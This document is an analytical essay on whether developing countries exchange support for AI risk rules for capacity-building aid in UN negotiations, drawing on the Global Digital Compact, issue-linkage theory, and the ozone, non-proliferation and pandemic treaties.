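# Capacity building as a bargaining chip in UN negotiations on AI

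## How the UN negotiates on AI and what capacity building means

Since 2023, the 193 member states of the United Nations have negotiated several texts on artificial intelligence. Two demands recur in the talks. Developing countries ask for help with training, data, computing power and funding, which diplomats call capacity building. Other governments, most of them richer, want shared rules on the risks of AI. It can seem that each side grants the other's demand in exchange for its own.

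Do governments that want processors for their universities and courses for their civil servants trade their support for rules on AI risk to get them, and does anyone accept the trade? Zambia came close to raising the matter in public in November 2026. Its delegation abstained on a draft resolution on AI governance because poor countries had no secure funds to take part in the next round of UN talks, as EconoTimes reported in *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). But the money was for attending a meeting, the draft mostly concerned the UN's own role, and EconoTimes mentions no offer from anyone to cover the shortfall. Whether Zambia's abstention counts as bargaining depends on how the UN produces its texts and on what several stock phrases mean.

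### How a General Assembly text comes about

Most of the texts at issue are resolutions of the General Assembly, where every member state has one vote. They are recommendations. As the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs explains in a handbook for delegates, they bind no state, except when they set what members pay into the UN's budgets, but they can give UN staff work to do. Each side in a bargain therefore offers mostly wording, because a state takes on no legal duty by accepting a paragraph on AI risk or on money.

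A text usually starts with a sponsor, the state that writes the draft and formally submits it. Other states can co-sponsor it to show strong support. The United States led the first Assembly resolution on AI in March 2024, and 123 countries, including China, co-sponsored it, according to the British newspaper Morning Star. Sponsors alone decide which changes to accept until the draft comes up for decision. After that, the whole membership can amend it.

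For larger negotiations, the Assembly's president appoints co-facilitators, ambassadors who draft on everyone's behalf. The ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia did this for the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement with the UN's broadest commitments on AI. They published a first version, the "zero draft", on 1 April 2024 and took delegations through three readings by mid-May, according to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*. Delegations add their proposals to such drafts in square brackets, with their names attached. The Swiss handbook illustrates this with an invented resolution on chocolate, in which the European Union and the developing countries both want to delete the word "Swiss". When delegates can't agree on new wording, they fall back on "agreed language", meaning phrases from earlier resolutions. Phrases from a resolution that passed by consensus carry more weight than phrases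 from one that went to a vote.

When a draft looks nearly finished, the facilitators put it under a silence procedure, which means the text is agreed unless a state objects before a deadline. States repeatedly broke silence on the Compact. The deadline for its third revision was 16 July 2024, and only the passages under objection would reopen, according to a post on a mailing list of ICANN, which coordinates the internet's system of names and addresses. In an email thread titled *Blog on the GDC and Internet governance* (2024), one participant, Chris Disspain, listed objectors including the developing countries' group, India, Russia, the United States, Britain and the European side. This is hearsay, but it suggests that both rich and poor states broke silence. Six states, including Russia, Iran and India, then disagreed with the fourth revision, according to Surasky (2024), an analyst of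 UN politics. The missing passages that Surasky mentions concerned technology companies' respect for national laws and a ban on unilateral sanctions, neither of which is a request for computing power.

The negotiations took place behind closed doors. The DNS Research Federation complained in *Making sense of the internet* that outsiders were "entirely blind" to what the states disagreed about. There is often no record because much of the bargaining takes place in what delegates call "informal informals", meetings without minutes or interpreters. If a state agreed to drop a sentence on risk in exchange for a promise of processors, it probably did so in one of these meetings. Drafts, votes and public statements preserve only traces of these discussions, so the absence of a recorded deal is weak evidence that none was made.

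The UN estimates in *How Decisions are Made at the UN* that about 80 per cent of Assembly resolutions pass by consensus. Consensus means only that nobody asked for a vote, so a state can go along with a text and still dislike parts of it. Most of the bargaining power comes from this practice, because one formal objection is enough to block consensus. The UN acknowledges in *Action Phase* that many delegations try to use this power to extract concessions. But a delegation that holds out too long may provoke a vote, lose it and forfeit whatever the others had conceded. Something similar happened to Russia on 22 September 2024, when it proposed a last-minute amendment to the Pact for the Future, which includes the Compact as an annex. The Republic of the Congo moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, according to the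 Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*. The Assembly then adopted the Pact and its annexes without a vote.

If states do vote, a simple majority of those voting yes or no decides most questions, and abstentions are not counted. The draft on which Zambia abstained passed in committee by 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions. The 79 votes in favour were 58 per cent of the votes counted but only 41 per cent of the UN's membership.

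States can also take back a concession by explaining their position before or after a decision and dissociating themselves from particular paragraphs. They can do this in public, on the same morning, with no consequence beyond some irritation. The United Nations published an automatic transcript of a committee meeting on trade in autumn 2025 that shows several states doing so. The European Union tried to delete four paragraphs, some of them aimed at its levy on carbon-intensive imports. It lost by 103 votes to 54, abstained on the resolution and dissociated itself from the paragraphs. India voted in favour but dissociated itself from three paragraphs of its own choosing. Argentina dissociated itself from every paragraph, in any of the resolutions, that did not fit its foreign policy.

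### The groups and the committee

Most states negotiate in groups. The largest is the Group of 77, which despite its name has 134 members, all developing countries. It usually speaks jointly with China on economic matters, as "G77 and China", although according to Surasky China is not formally a member. Two thirds of the UN's membership is 129 states, so a united G77 could pass any General Assembly resolution without votes from rich countries.

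The group is seldom so united on digital questions. Surasky read the declarations of its foreign ministers and leaders from 2016 to 2024 and found that members agreed on the need for more finance, technology transfer and capacity building, but were deeply divided over human rights and the role of companies and civil society. The declarations contained hardly any explicit mention of AI. The members knew what they wanted to receive well before they had a common view of AI governance.

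The European Union speaks through the member that holds its rotating presidency (Denmark in late 2025, Ireland in late 2026). Canada, Australia and New Zealand also often make joint statements. The United States has changed its position the most. It led the resolution of March 2024, but told the same 2025 committee meeting that it intended to disengage from most of the committee's resolutions that year. A United Nations voting record from that session lists only the United States and Argentina as voting against a text on information technology for development. Because most of the leading AI companies are American, the United States would be an obvious buyer in any supposed bargain, but it now seems unwilling.

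Russia belongs to neither the G77 nor the Western groups, but it has adopted the language of development. It introduced the divisive draft of November 2026, co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the supporters were countries that wanted a digital future free from the dictates of certain states and corporations, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). The Russian newspaper reports 42 abstentions, but the UN counted 47.

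That draft went through the Second Committee, which handles economic and financial matters and is one of six Assembly committees in which every member state sits. According to the Swiss handbook, from about 2017, the committee adopts some 35 to 45 resolutions a year, mostly by consensus. The G77 and China propose the majority, and the full Assembly, the plenary, must confirm them all. Consensus looks less secure now. On the day of the AI vote, the committee approved thirteen texts and took recorded votes on twelve. Difficult texts may well pile up at the end of a session, so one day may exaggerate the change. Still, if voting becomes routine, countries will gain less than they used to by threatening to block consensus.

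### What capacity building covers

In the AI section of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, governments undertake to help developing countries "access, develop, use and govern" AI systems. This help covers skills, institutions, data and computing power, all of which need funding. Building skills means training officials, engineers and teachers. Institutions include regulators with staff who can judge what a company tells them about its model. Data includes data sets that represent local languages and populations, and computing power means affordable access to the processors used to train and run models.

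The layers vary enormously in cost. A donor that runs a two-week course and a donor that pays for a data centre have both built capacity in the UN's sense, and both can report that they did. A developing country therefore learns very little from a promise of capacity building until it knows which layer the donor has in mind.

"Means of implementation" is the UN's term for the finance, technology and capacity building that developing countries need to carry out a commitment. In the Compact, governments say they will "enhance partnerships" to provide these means, including technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms". That condition leaves the owner of a technology, usually a company, free to set its price or refuse to share it, so no government has promised to hand anything over. The funding is also uncertain. Governments asked the Secretary-General, the UN's chief official, to develop voluntary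 ways of financing AI capacity building, and they stressed investment from business and philanthropy. A country that traded its vote for these terms would be relying on governments' hope that businesses and philanthropies will pay.

### What counts as risk

The terms on the other side of the supposed exchange are just as loosely defined. Frontier risk means the danger of severe harm from the most capable AI models, whether through help with building weapons, help with cyberattacks, or loss of human control over the systems. A safety norm here means a shared expectation, binding or not, that states or developers assess and limit the risks of AI systems.

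UN texts mostly use a broader phrase, "safe, secure and trustworthy". A hiring tool that marks down women fails that test, as does a clinic's system that leaks patient records or a public service that works only in English. In the Compact, governments promise to promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI that preserves linguistic and cultural diversity. The AI section calls for risk assessment, transparency and "robust human oversight", but it does not mention weapons or loss of control, or set a level of capability above which a model would need special care. The closest passage is a line in the preamble about new risks to humanity, "some of which are not yet fully known".

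This breadth is legitimate, since bias and exclusion may be the harms that most directly affect a country that uses foreign models and builds none. But counting every mention of trustworthy AI as a concession on safety would overstate the number of bargains. The same caution applies to the two bodies promised in the Compact, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. The Assembly set them up in 2025 to promote sustainable development and bridge digital divides, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. When the dialogue first met, in Geneva in July 2026, capacity building and safe, secure and trustworthy AI were two of its four themes. The organisers described the safety theme as "interoperability and compatibility of approaches", according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance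 inaugural meeting*. Making national rules compatible is useful, but it can go on for years without addressing frontier risk.

The Compact also applies only to the "non-military domain", and Russia's 2026 draft likewise left out military uses. This scope still includes criminal misuse of a commercial model but excludes a state's own weapons, which go to the First Committee, the UN's disarmament committee. According to the United Nations record, the committee voted 118 to 9 in 2025 for a text on the risks of AI in the command of nuclear weapons, with France and Russia among the nine. The United States also opposed that text, and on a separate resolution about military AI it warned against moving towards "a global governance regime", the Arms Control Association reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The Security Council, where five of the fifteen members have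 vetoes, is another venue. It held an open debate on AI in September 2025, which the UN's archive lists as *La inteligencia artificial y la paz y la seguridad internacionales* (2025).

This division of labour complicates the idea of a bargain. Development money and the gravest uses of AI are discussed in separate forums, often by different diplomats. A delegate in the Second Committee who wanted to trade computing power for restraint on weapons would have to involve colleagues working on a different text and timetable.

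### Three different claims about a bargain

A bargain over AI at the UN can mean at least three things. The strictest is an explicit trade, in which one state offers money or technology and another, in return, accepts wording on risk that it would otherwise have refused. Evidence for such a trade would be a conditional offer, a statement by someone who took part in the negotiations, or a state changing its position when the funding on offer changed. If states are trading in this way, better funding should lead to stronger rules.

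A package is looser than a trade, because each side adds its own paragraphs and tolerates the other's. The Compact looks like a package, with a scientific panel and affordable computing power a few lines apart. But the finished text would look the same if the two sides had traded hard for those lines, so the order in which paragraphs entered the drafts, and who objected to them, is better evidence than the final wording. In a package, more money may only make the document longer.

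Another claim is that developing countries refuse to discuss risk at all until somebody pays for development. Zambia's abstention slightly resembles such a refusal, but abstaining blocks nothing, and no safety norm was on offer. In a full refusal, states would strike out or hold up paragraphs on risk and give the lack of money as their reason.

### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
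|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Secretary-General publishes a policy brief proposing the contents of a Global Digital Compact, including AI governance |
| October 2023 | Sweden and Zambia become co-facilitators for the coming year's negotiations |
| 21 March 2024 | The General Assembly adopts its first resolution on AI, led by the United States |
| 1 April 2024 | The co-facilitators publish the Compact's zero draft |
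| 1 July 2024 | The Assembly adopts a resolution on AI capacity building, led by China |
| 16 July 2024 | States break silence on the Compact's third revision |
| Late August 2024 | States break silence on the fourth revision |
| 22 September 2024 | The Assembly adopts the Compact without a vote |
| August 2025 | The Assembly sets up the Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue through resolution 79/325 |
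| September 2025 | The Security Council holds an open debate on AI |
| 6–7 July 2026 | The Global Dialogue meets for the first time, in Geneva |
| September 2026 | The Security Council meets on frontier AI |
| November 2026 | The Second Committee approves Russia's draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions |
| December 2026 | The full Assembly is due to consider that draft |

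## When an exchange of aid for rules works

Governments have traded money for rules in other fields. Political scientists call this issue linkage, which means negotiating two separate matters together so that a state's gain on one makes up for its loss on the other. The theory explains when such a trade can succeed, and treaties on the ozone layer, nuclear weapons and pandemics show how these trades have gone.

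### Why two failing proposals can pass together

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, applied the economics of exchange to diplomacy. Linkage can benefit both sides, as trade does, when each gives up something it values less than what it gets. They observed, however, that most of the linkages in the news at the time came from states trying to carry their bargaining or veto power from one field into another.

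Trading aid for rules matters most when each proposal mainly benefits one side. Rich states may refuse to pay for a project abroad that would do more good than it costs, because the good goes to other countries. Poor states may refuse a rule that mostly protects the rich. Both proposals fail if governments negotiate them separately, but they can pass as a pair.

Rich states could also pay other states to accept the rule. Economists call this a side payment, meaning money or another benefit that induces a state to accept an agreement it would otherwise refuse. A fund for capacity building is a side payment in kind. Cash is flexible, but a minister defending the deal in parliament will probably find laboratories and training courses easier to explain than a payment for a signature.

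Linkage also changes which domestic groups lobby over a deal. The political scientist Christina Davis showed this in a 2004 study of American efforts to open Japanese and European farm markets. Farm lobbies could usually block a deal about farming alone. When governments negotiated agriculture and industrial goods together, industrial exporters had a reason to lobby against the farmers, and liberalisation became more likely. For linkage to work this way on AI, officials in donor capitals who worry about AI risk would have to lobby for the aid budget.

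Adding issues to a negotiation can backfire. In *Negotiation arithmetic*, Sebenius (1983) found that an extra issue can create or widen the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal, but can also shrink or destroy it. He found similar effects when negotiators add or remove parties, and warned that complexity, transaction costs and the need for more information can change the outcome. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, also noted the transaction costs of linking issues, although they considered linkage and money transfers probably the most popular proposals for building large coalitions.

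An exchange of aid for rules also depends on whether states can take one part of a package without the rest. Conconi and Perroni (2000), in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, modelled countries that can sign separate agreements with different partners on different subjects, and asked what changes when every agreement must span several subjects. The Global Digital Compact spans many subjects, but a government that wants only processors can still look for them elsewhere without accepting any commitments on risk.

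What a government counts as a concession can also change. Haas (1980) argued in *Why Collaborate?* that governments redefine and link issues as their knowledge and objectives change. A finance ministry that regards AI-assisted hacking as somebody else's problem will want something in return for accepting a safety norm. After an attack on its country's central bank, it may want the norm even if it gets nothing in return.

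### An illustrative example

Suppose rich states could set up a fund that would cost them 4 and be worth 5 to the countries receiving it. A safety norm would be worth 6 to the rich states but cost the recipients 2, perhaps in staff, paperwork and lost business. The numbers are illustrative and their units arbitrary.

| Proposal | Paying states | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Fund alone | −4 | +5 |
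| Norm alone | +6 | −2 |
| Both together | +2 | +3 |

The paying states reject the fund on its own, and the recipients reject the norm on its own. Both sides gain from the pair.

Within limits, the fund could be smaller or larger and still leave both sides better off. If its benefits shrink in proportion to its cost, a fund 40 per cent as large would cost the payers 1.6 and give the recipients 2, just enough to offset the burden of the norm. A fund 50 per cent larger than the original would cost 6 and use up everything the payers gain. Much of a real negotiation would therefore be about the fund's size, and states can fail to agree on one even when many sizes would suit both sides.

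The fund also does better than cash here. It costs the payers 4 and gives recipients a net gain of 3, while 4 in cash would give them a net gain of 2. A fund could be worth more to recipients than it costs if the payers can buy processors in bulk or already employ good teachers. But it could just as easily be worth less. If the payers design it around their own consultants and the recipients value it at only 1.5, the recipients will turn the deal down.

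### How the same deal falls apart

Recipients have to believe the money will come. If it comes with probability p, they can expect 5p from the fund but still bear the norm's cost of 2, so they lose from the exchange unless p is at least 0.4. The payers can expect 6 − 4p, so they gain more by delivering less. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* describes the general problem that when two sides perform at different times, the one that moves first risks exploitation. Recipients would normally move first, because the Assembly can adopt wording in a morning, whereas a fund pays out over years.

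Conditionality can fix this. Under it, a state receives a benefit only if it keeps a stated commitment. Donors usually want it so that they can cut off a country that ignores the norm, but it can also protect recipients. If recipients may suspend the norm whenever the money fails to arrive, they lose 2 only when they get the 5. Their expected gain becomes 3p, which is positive however small p is. The payers' expected gain becomes 2p, so they now lose by defaulting. This only works for duties that a country can suspend. A government can stop phasing out a chemical, but it can't easily retract a phrase once it has become agreed language at the UN.

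The deal can fail if another supplier improves the recipients' outside option, which is what they can get elsewhere if they refuse. If that supplier gives them 4 of the 5 units for free, the fund adds only 1, and accepting the norm in return would leave them 1 worse off. The payers could still save the deal by offering help that the other supplier lacks. At the prices in the example, 2 units of such help would cost them only 1.6.

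The payers have outside options too. Suppose a handful of countries host nearly all the developers of dangerous models, and a norm among those countries alone would give the payers 5 of the 6 units they want. The payers would then offer at most 1 unit for everyone else's agreement.

Payers will also offer little aid for a weak norm. If the norm is non-binding and they value it at only 1, they will not pay 4 for it. They might pay something under 1, and since recipients probably give up very little by accepting a non-binding norm, a small deal may still be possible, in which they accept vague wording on risk in return for vague wording on money. Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish that deal from a package without any trade.

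So far the recipients have disliked the norm. Suppose instead that they want it for their own protection and value it at 1. It should now pass without any fund, but the recipients may still hold out for payment, because the payers stand to lose 6 if the talks fail and the recipients only 1. Their threat to block the norm is partly a bluff, since carrying it out would hurt them too. It can work if the payers are in a hurry, or if the recipients care about their reputation in later negotiations. So a country may demand money for agreeing to safety rules even if it wants them.

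Adding a third issue can defeat a deal that would otherwise succeed. Some recipients might add a ban on unilateral sanctions, which is worth 1 to them and leaves the payers 3 worse off. The payers' gain of 2 then becomes a loss of 1, so they reject the whole deal, including the fund and the norm. The Compact's drafters faced such a demand over sanctions.

The example also treats the paying states as one actor, but each would prefer the others to pay. Without a formula for dividing the cost, a fund may stay empty even if it is worth the money to the group as a whole.

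### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The original text let developing countries delay their cuts by ten years but created no fund to help them, and China and India stayed out. Both used few CFCs per person at the time, but they had leverage because building refrigerator industries on CFCs for their huge populations would have undone much of what other countries achieved by giving the chemicals up.

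When the parties met in London in June 1990, Finland's environment minister said in the opening speech that a major task was to make money and technology available to developing countries so that they could take part, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). The parties agreed on an interim fund of $160 million over three years, with up to $80 million more if further countries joined. They had China and India in mind. Days later in the British Parliament, the opposition's Bryan Gould welcomed both the two countries' inclusion and the principle of a fund, according to Hansard (1990), the parliamentary record. China formally joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By December 1992 a British minister was referring to a $240 million fund, according to Hansard (1992).

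Few bargains between states are this clear. The offer included a specific sum of money, the sum depended on which states joined, and two holdouts changed their position after the offer was made.

The permanent rules deal with most of the ways the example failed. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10*, rich parties commit to covering "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra expense that the rules cause. They share the bill according to the UN scale of assessments, the formula that also divides the UN's own budget, and their contributions must come on top of other aid. If the parties can't reach consensus on money, a decision needs two thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others, so neither group can outvote the other.

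The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* contains the protection for recipients. Developing countries' implementation of their duties "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial co-operation" and the transfer of technology. A country that has taken all practicable steps, and still can't comply because this help was inadequate, may notify the Secretariat. Until the parties meet to consider the complaint, nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against it. This is weaker than a right to suspend the rules, since the other parties decide what happens next, but it gives donors some reason not to default. Recipients understood this leverage. The signatories of one declaration in the Ozone Secretariat's records urged donors to honour their pledges and warned of a "very negative impact" on developing countries' commitment to the phase-out.

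Donors got some control in return. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre 2000) describes how the fund's executive committee of fourteen member states rejected every work programme that the UN agencies and the World Bank submitted to its third meeting, because the programmes were confusing and overlapped. The agencies were shocked, and coordinated better afterwards.

The parties have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The fund persuaded countries to join, but other pressures already favoured the agreement. DeSombre stresses that American law had pushed companies to look for substitutes, and that DuPont, the main CFC manufacturer, supported international rules during the negotiations. American producers did not want foreign competitors to escape restrictions they faced themselves, and makers of substitutes expected new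 customers abroad. The Protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, which made staying out less attractive.

For a long time it was unclear whether the recipients would keep their side of the bargain. DeSombre wrote in 2000 that large developing countries might still refuse to phase the chemicals out, and saw this risk as a direct result of how the treaty had enticed them to join. They had received money for years before their main deadlines. The fear proved largely unfounded.

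In 2016 the parties extended the arrangement to HFCs, a group of refrigerants that warm the climate. Under this Kigali Amendment, most developing countries had to freeze their use from 2024. Their production and consumption began to fall in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). By October 2026 the fund had approved initial plans in 91 countries totaling $174.5 million, or about $1.9 million per country. Sums that small can't have paid for the whole transition, which suggests that a side payment doesn't need to be large once companies have a decent alternative to sell.

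The parties still dispute the price 36 years after London. An expert panel estimated that the fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the parties settled on $695 million, the Ozone Secretariat reported, which is 41 to 57 per cent of the estimate. Only $360 million of that is new money, and the other $335 million is carried over. Slow spending may therefore explain part of the gap, but donors have clearly not treated the experts' estimate as an amount they must pay.

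Checking compliance is comparatively easy, because the chemicals end up in the air, where scientists can measure them. Countries report their own data, and an implementation committee deals with those that miss their targets (Victor 1996 assesses the procedure's first six years). Even so, the amounts countries report of one potent gas, HFC-23, don't match what scientists observe in the atmosphere. In November 2026 the parties discussed new monitoring stations, mainly for the global South, but could not agree on them.

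The governments that designed the fund also tried to stop it from becoming a precedent. The last paragraph of Article 10 declares that the mechanism is "without prejudice to any future arrangements" on other environmental issues. The governments evidently expected other negotiators to ask for a similar fund.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy, and all parties agree to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for that purpose. The five recognised nuclear powers also promise to negotiate on disarmament. Almost every country has joined, although India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and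 North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises a much vaguer benefit than the ozone treaty. Nobody owes a particular country a reactor, and no schedule sets out what an exporter must share. The IAEA runs a technical cooperation programme, mostly for work such as cancer treatment, crop breeding and water management, but it relies mainly on voluntary contributions. The programme is also poorly targeted as a reward for giving up nuclear weapons, since India, Pakistan and Israel belong to the IAEA and can take part without having joined the treaty.

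The aid may also help countries break the promise. Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist, concluded in a 2009 article that countries receiving help under bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced security threats. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found in 2014 that countries were also more likely to pursue weapons if the IAEA's own programme gave them assistance related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which covers the making and reprocessing of reactor fuel.

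These are correlations, and a government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to ask for fuel-cycle training. Statistical controls can only partly separate the effect of the help from the government's motives. Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. These programmes add technical capacity, but they also attract scrutiny and make a country depend on foreign suppliers, who can cut it off.

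Together, the studies suggest that the kind of aid matters more than the amount. Help with radiotherapy does little for a nuclear weapons programme, whereas help with fuel production might do a lot. Similarly, an AI course for regulators is unlikely to make anyone more dangerous, but a recipient can use a large cluster of processors to run a hospital system or a hacking operation.

The treaty's other advantage is that its inspectors give suppliers some basis for deciding when to stop aid, although they missed the secret weapons programme that Iraq ran in the 1980s as a party to the treaty. In 2007 the IAEA's board cut back technical aid to Iran after the Security Council imposed sanctions over uranium enrichment. Iran carried on enriching. It had already obtained centrifuge designs through a black market run by the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan, so the IAEA could not withhold the technology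 that mattered most.

### The Pandemic Agreement

The most recent attempt at such an exchange is still unfinished. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many developing countries shared virus samples quickly and then waited for vaccines. To prevent a repeat, the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. According to the text published by the WHO, countries would rapidly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and, "on an equal footing", the benefits from using them. In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would give the WHO access to a targeted 20 per cent of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it produced them. It would donate at least 10 per cent of its output and reserve the rest of the 20 per cent at affordable prices.

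Those percentages were among the developing countries' main requests, and negotiators settled them before the final day. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025) reports that the last dispute, after more than 24 hours of continuous talks, was about technology transfer. Some countries wanted it to be strictly voluntary and others wanted stronger obligations. The agreed text uses the phrase "as mutually agreed" for transfer, which is close to the wording in the Global Digital Compact.

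The negotiators of the pandemic agreement planned for every part of the exchange to start at the same time, so that neither side would have to move first. Manufacturers would sign legally binding contracts with the WHO. But the negotiators left the details to an annex, and under the resolution from the WHO (2025), the agreement cannot open for signature until the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopts that annex. It then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic pandemic agreement* (2025).

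Negotiators missed the May 2026 deadline for the annex and got another year (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). On 13 November they reaffirmed that they would finish by May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*). Until they finish, manufacturers have no obligation under the agreement to supply doses.

The two sides mostly disagree about when the obligation to share benefits begins. African countries want each country or region to keep control of its samples and data, and they want manufacturers to sign a contract on benefits before getting access. More than 80 developing countries had submitted draft contracts along these lines by December 2025. The European Union prefers a mix of access routes, including existing open databases. According to Buder, the EU and other industrialised countries fear that full contractual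 duties from the earliest stages of research would slow science, burden small companies and tempt users to bypass the system.

James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns on access to medicines, agrees with developing countries about sharing vaccines but doubts their method. *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love 2026) argues that withholding samples gives no reliable leverage because manufacturers have an outside option. They can find the same pathogens elsewhere, and countries share them non-exclusively. Love would rather impose the duty to share vaccines when governments authorise and buy the products, since that is when they have power over companies.

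Pakistan gave the developing countries' reply at the talks in early November. Its delegate said that having a sequence available somewhere is not the same as "timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access", and that countries will share faster when they can see what they get in return (Cullinan 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The argument has some merit, because a company racing to make a vaccine would rather have reliable samples this week than uncertain ones next month. But it means these countries' leverage comes from offering speed and legal certainty, which is worth less than control over the only supply.

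Linkage may have helped make this agreement possible, but the EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, leans towards the view that linkage is now preventing it. In September 2026 he complained that the annex was holding the whole agreement "hostage" and criticised the other side's "transactional approach", according to Cullinan (2026), in *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*. The agreement's provisions on disease prevention and supply chains have to wait as well. While the talks dragged on, an unusually fast Ebola outbreak was spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

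Yet a text without the exchange might never have won the developing countries' support in 2025. The talks have not broken down either. The September round ended without consensus, but delegations described a calm atmosphere and said positions were converging, according to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*. For now, the exchange has produced an agreement but delayed its effects by at least two years. Developing countries seem willing to accept that delay because they learned in the last pandemic that promises without contracts did little for them.

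### What the UN's AI texts are missing

The table compares the three treaties with the Global Digital Compact.

| Agreement | Binding duties | What the sides can withhold | Who pays | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Phase-out dates | Participation; grants | Rich parties, by a fixed formula | Parties and atmospheric scientists |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | No weapons; inspections | Restraint; reactors, fuel and know-how | Suppliers and voluntary donors | IAEA inspectors |
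| Pandemic Agreement (not in force) | Sharing of samples; contracts with manufacturers | Pathogen samples; vaccines | Participating manufacturers | Still under negotiation |
| Global Digital Compact | None | Consensus; voluntary help | Nobody in particular | Nobody |

Without these duties, a government that worries about dangerous models has little reason to offer aid in return for the Compact's wording on risk, and one that needs processors has little reason to accept rules in return for the wording on money. Each side can reasonably answer the other's weak promise with a weak promise of its own, and neither has an obvious reason to make a stronger one first.

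A binding text would not be enough. The Pandemic Agreement would create obligations, but they have no effect while governments argue over how to enforce the exchange. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted more than half a century, although its duties are strong on one side and rather loose on the other. This is partly because most members would probably not want their neighbours to have nuclear weapons even if they got nothing in return. If developing countries come to see the risks of frontier AI in the same way, a safety norm could last with only modest aid.

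The lack of a funder is a narrower problem, and perhaps an easier one. The ozone fund set contributions with the formula that every UN member already accepts for its dues. The General Assembly can't make states contribute to a separate fund for processors, but it can add items to the UN budget, which members have to pay. Travel money like Zambia wanted, or a small training programme, could fit in that budget if members agreed, but a data centre in every region would not.

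It is harder to say what developing countries could withhold in negotiations on AI. China and India could have produced enough CFCs to defeat the ozone treaty. A country with an outbreak has the first samples of the pathogen, though only for a while. Most developing countries have no frontier models to restrain, so their refusal to sign a safety norm would barely change the immediate danger. They can block consensus on a text, and some of them control markets, minerals or data that AI companies want. How much aid a rich government would offer for any of these depends on whether it needs every country to agree or only the states where the most capable models are built.

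Verification may be the hardest part to copy. Recipients can count the processors they are given, so they would know fairly soon whether the help had arrived. Compliance with the rules is much harder to check. A government may promise that its developers test their models for dangerous abilities, but outsiders can't confirm this by sampling the air, as they can with some pollutants, and companies guard both the models and the test results. A donor that can't tell whether the norm is working will be reluctant to keep paying for it, and will find it hard to justify ending aid to any recipient.

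## What developing countries ask for and what they can withhold

The G77 asked for money and technology in almost all of a dozen statements on AI and digital governance between May 2023 and July 2026. It never said in these statements that it would accept rules on AI risk only if it received either in return. Its wording and the order of its priorities changed over the period.

### How the demands changed

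A Cuban diplomat delivered the *Statement of the Group of 77 and China* (2023) on 25 May 2023, during early consultations on the Compact. The group was willing to explore norms and regulatory standards for AI, provided their purpose was "to achieve and accelerate sustainable development". It also proposed an international technology framework that would give developing countries preferential access to advanced technologies and end "discriminatory restrictions". Preferential access means better terms than other buyers get, and companies that sell processors as fast as they can make them have little reason to offer such terms.

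The G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2024), which Uganda delivered on 12 February, was sharper in tone. (Nearly all the later statements have the same title, so only their dates tell them apart.) The group complained that the co-facilitators' issues paper did not mention technology transfer, although the group had raised the subject repeatedly. It called for "ending technological monopoly" and for states to refrain from unilateral economic, financial or trade measures. Such measures include sanctions and, on a broad reading, American export controls on advanced processors. Since the controls are aimed mainly at China, and sanctions affect members such as Cuba and Iran, the demand about unilateral measures probably matters far more to a few countries than to most of the group.

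On 29 February the G77 asked for the Compact's review process to monitor whether developing countries were receiving finance, technology and training. In its April response to the zero draft, it said the "excessive caveating" of technology transfer with the words "voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms" was unacceptable. The final Compact still included "on mutually agreed terms".

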